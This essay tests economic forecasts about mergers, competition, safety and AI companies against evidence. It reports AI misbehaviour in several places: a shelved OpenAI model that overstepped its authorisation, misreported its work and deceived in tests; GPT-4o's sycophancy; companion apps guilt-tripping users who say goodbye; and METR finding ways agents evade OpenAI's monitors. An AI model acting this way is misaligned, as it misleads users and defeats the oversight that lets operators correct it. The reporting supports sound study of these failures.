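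Much of the increase came within a month. The medicines regulator had told companies to sell smaller packs, and GSK cut one popular pack from 30 tablets to 20 but lowered its price only from 41.5 kronor to 38.5. The price per tablet rose 39%, though a shopper looking at the price of the box would have seen a discount. Aspirin makers also had to shrink their packs, but their prices rose much less.

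The forecast was less accurate about individual companies, and other simulations have missed by more.

| Merger | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish paracetamol, both companies | +34% | +42% |
| Swedish paracetamol, AZT's brands | +21% | +43% |
| Swedish paracetamol, GSK's brands | +60% | +46% |
| Swedish aspirin, sold by competitors | +1% | +11% |
| Procter & Gamble and Tambrands (tampons) | About +1% | At least +5% |
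| Three American airline mergers, 2008–2013, with the largest plausible cost savings | −2.9% to −5.1% | About zero |

The tampon figures come from Weinberg's *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (2011), and the airline figures from Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto's *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses* (2025). The largest test, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* by Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, covers 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than actually occurred, but they were still more useful than the usual rule of thumb, which treats a merger as suspect if it leaves too few companies in the market.

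### Why the simulations miss

A standard merger simulation changes who owns the products and holds almost everything else fixed. It assumes that customers' preferences, companies' costs and the way companies compete stay the same (Weinberg and Hosken, *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*), although a merger can change all three.

*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters, 2006) examined five airline mergers from the 1980s and found that standard simulations generally didn't forecast fares accurately. In an earlier version, Peters traced most of the remaining error to changes in the airlines' costs or in how hard they competed, and less of it to new competitors and shifts in demand.

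Even after a merger, it is difficult to separate the effects of lower costs from those of weaker competition. Fares barely changed after the three later airline mergers. Aryal and colleagues point out that either the mergers saved little money, or they saved a lot and the airlines kept it because they were competing less. The change in fares caused by a merger is also an estimate, because researchers can't observe what fares would have been without it. Under one standard method, the mergers appeared to cut fares by 4% to 7.5%, but a small change to the method made this effect almost disappear.

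The type of model also matters. *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger* examined an oil company's purchase of a Los Angeles refinery in 2013, which had little or no effect on petrol prices. A standard model predicted an effect that the data ruled out, but the prediction from a model built for the petrol market was consistent with the data. It is easier to build an accurate model once the result is known, so the Swedish forecast deserves more credit.

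Even in Sweden, the economists gave the authority a range of answers. A different model of demand lowered the forecast price rise from 34% to 13%, and assuming that the merger would cut costs by 25% brought it close to zero in some versions. The authority then wrote that the simulations did not indicate significant price rises, which was true only if the savings were large. It also expected new competitors because Sweden was about to end the state's monopoly on pharmacies, but few entered, and they came late. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that American regulators approved several airline mergers in the 1980s on a similar argument, that other airlines could easily enter.

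These economists had years of sales records, a single action to predict and a result they could measure within two years, yet they sometimes missed the size of the change by a factor of five. Someone who uses a company's business model to predict how much the company will harm society has much less to work with and should expect larger errors.

### When competition protects customers

Competition works best when the person who chooses the product also suffers if it is bad, and finds out soon. Swedish shoppers could compare two brands of paracetamol, and prices jumped when one company owned both. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors who use those forecasts pay for them indirectly and learn within months whether an analyst was right.

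Competition works badly when the person choosing wants a low standard and somebody else is harmed by it. For example, a driver wants the car to pass its emissions test, even if the neighbours then breathe dirtier exhaust. Issuer-pays credit ratings have the same problem. In these cases, more competitors give the customer more chances to find one that will accept the low standard. The first to do so is often a newcomer, which has little reputation to lose and may not survive long enough to build one.

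Airlines are in between, because passengers want safety but can't judge it. A legal minimum helps because it stops airlines from undercutting each other on safety and leaves them to compete on fares.

### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More competition makes rating agencies too generous | Untested | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
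| Competing garages pass cars that should fail | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Airline deregulation makes flying more dangerous | Untested | Partly held | Failed | Untested |
| Sweden's paracetamol merger raises prices | Held | Held | Held | Held |

The effect premise partly held for the garages because more dirty cars stayed on the road, but the study didn't measure the extra pollution. The counterforce premise is untested for airlines, since none of them has flown without federal safety rules. In Sweden, the merged company lost only about three percentage points of the painkiller market after raising its prices, so the increase was almost certainly profitable.

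## Forecasts about AI companies and how they have fared so far

As with rating agencies and airlines, some people predict that competition will lead AI companies to neglect safety, while others predict that customers and courts will punish any company that does. Forecasters also disagree about the products. Some expect companies to build AI assistants that hold people's attention and please advertisers, as Brin and Page expected of search engines, while others expect paying customers to keep assistants useful and honest. The industry is young, so there is more evidence about what the companies have done than about how it has affected anyone else.

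### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled the pessimistic forecast mathematically two years before OpenAI existed. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

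A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

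s × e / µ = 1 / n, or s = µ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. Take five teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. Each chooses a safety level of 2/5, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, s reaches its cap and there is no disaster. With five teams and half the enmity, the chance of disaster is 20%.

In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 67% if each of the five teams knows its own capability, and it is also about 67% if they all know each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks.

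The model predicts a clear direction, but not how much safety a company will give up or when, because nobody knows the real values of µ and e. It also has one winner and no customers. Real AI companies sell one AI model after another, and a customer who has a bad experience with one can buy the next from another company.

### Customers who want fewer accidents

The optimistic forecast is based on those customers having a reason to want safer models. A travel agency whose chatbot gives people bad legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose business or have to pay a penalty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) works out what this incentive implies when one supplier sells access to a model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before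 they compete for business. In the main version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

In Tsoy's model, firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Suppose there are five firms, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm aims for about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

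The supplier may invest too little because its fee captures only part of the benefit. For example, if it charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and its safety data are only moderately useful for each customer's task, it collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains separately. More competition can also reduce total spending on safety because it cuts the profits that fund this spending.

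Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, "too much" safety means more than suits the companies, not more than suits the public. The two models are therefore compatible, because a company could work hard to stop its assistant from insulting people and still do too little to prevent a disaster that no customer could foresee.

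Companies' public disclosures fit this split. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, which customers can already sue over, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. However, a company may work on a risk without mentioning it, and the sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they weren't publicly traded.

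Customers also disagree about what restraint they want from AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Claude, but the refusal led so many consumers to download the app that it reached the top of Apple's American chart.

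### Promises loosened and tightened

Since 2023, AI companies have published rules for how they will handle dangerous models, which makes it easier to see when their plans change.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models | Tighter |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, which limits the release of high-risk models | Tighter |
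| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own, but adds regular public risk reports | Mixed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring of more training runs and stronger evidence of good behaviour | Tighter |

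In 2025, OpenAI wrote something close to the race model into its company policy. It said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It also said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause permits looser standards but doesn't show that OpenAI adopted any.

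Anthropic gave a similar reason the following year. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". His statement clearly fits what forecasters expected in 2013. The two companies' explanations are good evidence for the response premise, although a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has a reason to blame its competitors.

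Laws are starting to replace some of these voluntary promises, and companies can't withdraw from a law as easily as they can rewrite their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

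In the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed its own model development, which the simplest version of the race forecast would not predict. It had preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

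OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. These are real sacrifices, but the delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra within about a week. Gonzales (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that the company considered the model better aligned but acknowledged that its written reasoning was harder to monitor.

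A month later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported more deception in internal tests, according to the *Milwaukee Sun* article "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

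The cancellation counts against the forecast that competition will make a company ship whatever it has. But it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it looks, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. A business that lets such a model handle its files will notice the damage and end its contract. Tsoy's customers would have wanted OpenAI to hold this model back even if nobody had worried about catastrophe. A better test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers love and only its safety team distrusts.

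### Moonshot's hacking scores

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Its users might have wanted those skills, but Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

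Moonshot measured how much ability its model lost by training without the hacking material. On the company's own test of whether a model can break into software through genuine flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so leaving the material out put Moonshot's model behind DeepSeek's instead of ahead of it. Moonshot accepted this lower rank for the sake of safety, contrary to the race model's prediction that a competitor would avoid doing so.

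Even so, the previous Kimi model had solved only 33.3%, so Moonshot made its product much better at hacking, though not by as much as it could have. It also lost little of what most customers pay for, since the new model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. And Moonshot had reasons besides safety to be careful, as the White House had accused it in July of using banned chips.

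### What outside reviewers found

Release decisions show what companies do when they find a problem, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined whether they would find one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

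In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the recent changes to the company's policy. A company that sets its own limits also decides whether it has reached them, and it has a stake in both decisions.

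METR also published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October. Two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents and found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. Until that summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such reinforcement learning runs on its stronger models.

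These gaps are what the pessimists would expect, but they don't prove that competition caused them. Overseeing a model that may be hiding something is difficult, and a company with no rivals might have made the same mistakes, though no such company exists for comparison. The reviews are also some evidence against the pessimists' view, since both companies let critics in and accepted embarrassing conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. Its own risk report also discusses lapses, including, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

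### Asking to be slowed down

Some people at AI companies have asked governments to slow the race to develop AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

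In November, Amodei set out proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Stigler would have been suspicious too, because such rules burden newcomers more and a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and a leaked draft of its AI bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, didn't think it was clearly better than no bill.

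But in the race model, self-interest leads to the same request as a sincere fear of disaster. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, each team has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner's AI works 40% of the time, so the race is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to each team. If all five agreed to be fully safe, it would be worth 0.2 to each, two and a half times as much. A team that chose full safety alone would win only about 3% of the time, so the race would be worth about 0.03 to it. A perfectly selfish team would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, and would keep racing until it got one.

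Anthropic did something close to this. In June it called for a global pause (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August it said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Critics can fairly call this convenient, but it isn't evidence that the company was insincere.

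A proposal's contents are more informative than the motives behind it. A mandatory wait before a stronger model builds its successor would hurt the leading companies most, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back small ones. Overriding state laws would help the leaders. Profit also explains the employees' letter less well than the executives' calls, though many employees own shares in their companies. DuPont's history suggests that motive may matter less than it seems. The company backed limits on CFCs partly for profit, and the ozone layer still benefited.

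On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust law usually stops companies from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown would give them less. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to be wary of agreeing to slow down, the one arrangement that would make all five teams in the model better off.

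### Flattery before there were advertisements

Forecasts about AI assistants holding people's attention are mostly based on the history of social media, so they treat advertising as the cause. But ChatGPT had no advertisements when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used, on 25 April 2025. The new version praised terrible business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

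OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The *New York Times* later reported that people in the trial had been more likely to come back each day.

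Researchers had predicted this. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, which implies that a model trained on people's approval will learn to flatter. Their prediction was about training incentives rather than business incentives, but the two overlap when a company treats approval as a sign that its product is selling.

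Reputational pressure quickly countered the worst flattery, because anyone could see that the praise was absurd. Milder flattery is harder to notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

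Events at OpenAI in 2025 count against the forecast that paying customers will demand candour. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, users protested, and within days it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about one user in a thousand still chose it each day.

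### Subscriptions and advertisements

Advertising gives a company a reason to get people to send more messages, while subscriptions give it a reason to keep them subscribed but not to increase their use. Suppose answering a message costs the company half a cent. An extra message from a subscriber who has already paid for the month loses it half a cent, but if an advertisement next to the answer earns one cent, the extra message makes a profit of half a cent. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected.

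Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying in 2025. At $20 a month, the five subscribers among every 100 users pay a total of $1,200 a year. Facebook earned about $227 from each American or Canadian user in 2023, nearly all of it from advertising. If a chatbot earned a tenth of that from each of the other 95 users, it would make almost $2,160 a year, more than it gets from the subscribers.

Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American adults using the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. The company labelled the advertisements, placed them below ChatGPT's answers, and promised that they would not influence those answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. By late March the test was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $100 million a year, compared with more than $20 billion a year from everything else.

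Competitors saw an opportunity, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in Super Bowl commercials. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January that there were no plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, although Google already showed them in its AI search results. Meta had begun using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Competition therefore gave people who dislike advertising an alternative, but it did not keep advertising out of the industry.

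Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, made the best forecast that has a clear date. She wrote in the *New York Times* in February 2026 that the first advertisements would probably follow the company's principles, but that later ones might not, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its rules. Her forecast is more careful than most such forecasts because it allows for good behaviour at first, but it sets no deadline. Google took 13 years to drop the coloured background behind its advertisements, so a few months of labelled advertisements in ChatGPT are little evidence either way.

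If OpenAI did break its promise, users might not notice, so its concern for its reputation would do little to protect them. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. The 179 participants struggled to detect the ads and tended to prefer the answers that contained them.

### Companion apps

Apps that offer an artificial friend or partner depend most on attachment, and many charge subscriptions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular ones responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages, though often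 out of curiosity or anger, and made them more likely to say they would leave the app. One of the six, a wellness app, did none of this, so companion apps can do business without these tactics.

The measured effects on users depend on how long a study lasts. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025, and those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers assigned the types of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

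Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of the design itself. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and assigned the versions at random in trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. A month of use did not detectably improve their mental or social health. These results support the forecast that such designs can make people want something that doesn't benefit them much, but they don't show serious harm, and the participants were all adults.

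The worst alleged harms involve teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families later sued too. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 and agreed to settle the cases in January 2026. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. The lawsuits did change the product, as optimists about liability would have predicted, but only after families had identified a victim and a company to sue.

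### Verdicts

For the second and fifth forecasts, which are optimistic, the premises concern spending on safety and charging subscriptions.

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition makes AI companies neglect safety, with catastrophic results | Untested | Partly held | Untested | Partly held |
| Customers and liability make AI companies safe | Untested | Partly held | Untested | Partly held |
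| Companies build assistants to hold attention, and users suffer | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Assistants favour advertisers over users | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Subscriptions keep assistants honest | Partly held | Held | Failed | Partly held |

The payoff premise is untested for both safety forecasts, because nobody has measured whether a company earns more by cutting safety or by paying for it. The response premise partly held for both, since companies loosened their promises and blamed competitors but also delayed models at some cost. Neither forecast's predicted effect on catastrophic risk has been tested.

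The prediction that subscription income would keep AI companies from building products that flatter users or try to stop them leaving has failed. GPT-4o flattered users and companion apps pressured them to stay, though the companies behind them earned their income largely from subscriptions. The prediction that assistants that hold people's attention would harm them has been partly supported. Flattery changed how people handled their conflicts, but no trial has measured lasting harm or included teenagers.

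## Long-range AI forecasts and whether other industries are a guide to them

Most forecasts about AI companies concern their products and safety policies over the next few years. Two works from 2025 use similar reasoning to predict that ordinary people will lose most of their influence over companies and governments. Neither prediction depends on a company acting maliciously or an AI system disobeying its owner.

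### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments need people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators can't mistreat everyone. Voting and boycotts also help protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

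The payoff premise is that companies and governments gain by replacing people with AI, which works around the clock and can be copied cheaply. The response premise is that they will do so because any that refuse will lose business or military power to rivals that do. The effect premise is that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. In the milder version, people remain rich but have little say in anything. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

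The most original part is the counterforce premise, in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies can make the problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer needs them, and the companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing voters and politicians.

The forecast is hard to test early because years of rising wages would fit both it and a much more optimistic one. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

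*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But they don't show that it would fail, and opposition is already visible. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Jedlička doesn't find opposition entirely reassuring, because a violent conflict over AI could do great damage before the technology itself did.

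### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy based on AI with states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to neglect people for the same reason.

Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a 30% tax rate, the state gets back $180,000, so the schooling pays for itself. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $100,000, the state gets back only $30,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the schools, but one that faced elections might keep them open, just as governments already pay for the care of people who will never work again.

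The research on oil is not settled enough to support the comparison. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) reviewed 43 studies in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*. About 40% of the estimates showed natural resources slowing growth, 20% showed them speeding it up, and the rest showed no clear effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found that oil did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm to democracy began in the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign oil companies had been keeping.

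The link between taxes and services is better supported. Luis Martínez compared how Colombian towns used extra property tax and extra oil royalties, and found that the tax money improved local services much more. This is close to what Drago and Laine's argument requires, although the towns didn't abandon their residents.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* explains such differences by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion and had good reason to buy support.

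Norway is a different kind of exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds roughly $300,000 for each citizen. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies mostly did not. This gives some reason for hope about the leading American AI companies, since they operate in an established democracy.

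Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could protect a ruler from the sort of rebellion that helped Omanis. They may be right, but every oil state so far has needed human soldiers, so we have to judge the claim by its reasoning rather than by the history of oil states.

The oil states Kuwait and Qatar also look more like the milder version of *Gradual Disempowerment* than the widespread poverty that Drago and Laine fear, since their citizens have little power over their rulers but receive generous benefits. The Gulf's migrant workers are a problem for both arguments because they show that being needed doesn't guarantee influence. Gulf economies can't run without these workers, yet the workers have few rights.

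A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different objection, that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerously capable. Drago and Laine assume that powerful people will still control such AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers the collapse of democratic institutions unlikely but very bad, and thinks a future of abundance and freedom is also possible.

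### What had happened by late 2026

There is some evidence that employers are replacing people with AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

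The forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* covers decisions as well as work, and employers have been slower to hand decisions over to AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If one of the companies most skilled at using AI still needs this much human involvement, an ordinary business probably needs more.

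There is no direct evidence for or against the later premises. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI, and no institution has stopped needing people, so nobody has observed how such an institution would treat them. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a state whose tax revenue comes to depend on AI companies as Saudi Arabia's depends on oil.

### Normal or abnormal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think past technologies are the best guide available. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the spread of a technology into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only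 the first stage or two. Factory owners who replaced steam power with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the motors, which took decades.

They also expect institutions to be careful where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, and failures like that make hospitals cautious. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that improving an AI system's design can't remove external obstacles such as regulation.

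The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that cautious institutions are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group also thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than other adopters. If AI companies use AI to build much better AI, slow adoption by insurers and hospitals won't delay them. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, a large omission in an argument about arms races.

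In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues also say that no earlier technology could accelerate its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan again described the framework as correct unless a break of this kind occurs, but doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

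### Checking the claims about use

Both sides cite accurate figures that measure different things. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, double the share two years earlier, and calculates that the internet took about five years to spread as far. But Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a 2024 estimate that AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the figure at 5.7% in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Gallup reported in January 2026 that 12% of employees used AI daily and about half never used it in their jobs.

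The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. The questions differ, but a sixfold gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

Some of the evidence for slow adoption was soon out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT had grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its initial surge, but by October 2025 it had 800 million a week. They also noted that on a given day, fewer than 1% of users chose its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. When OpenAI began choosing the model automatically in August 2025, Sam Altman reported that the share among free users rose to 7% within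 days. The obstacle had been a menu, which OpenAI could remove overnight, but other obstacles to adoption, such as the need to reorganise a hospital, are harder to remove.

They also predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots in a contest on general questions. About a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. AI systems also took the top two places in that September's Metaculus Cup, which was open to people. The prediction hasn't quite failed, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

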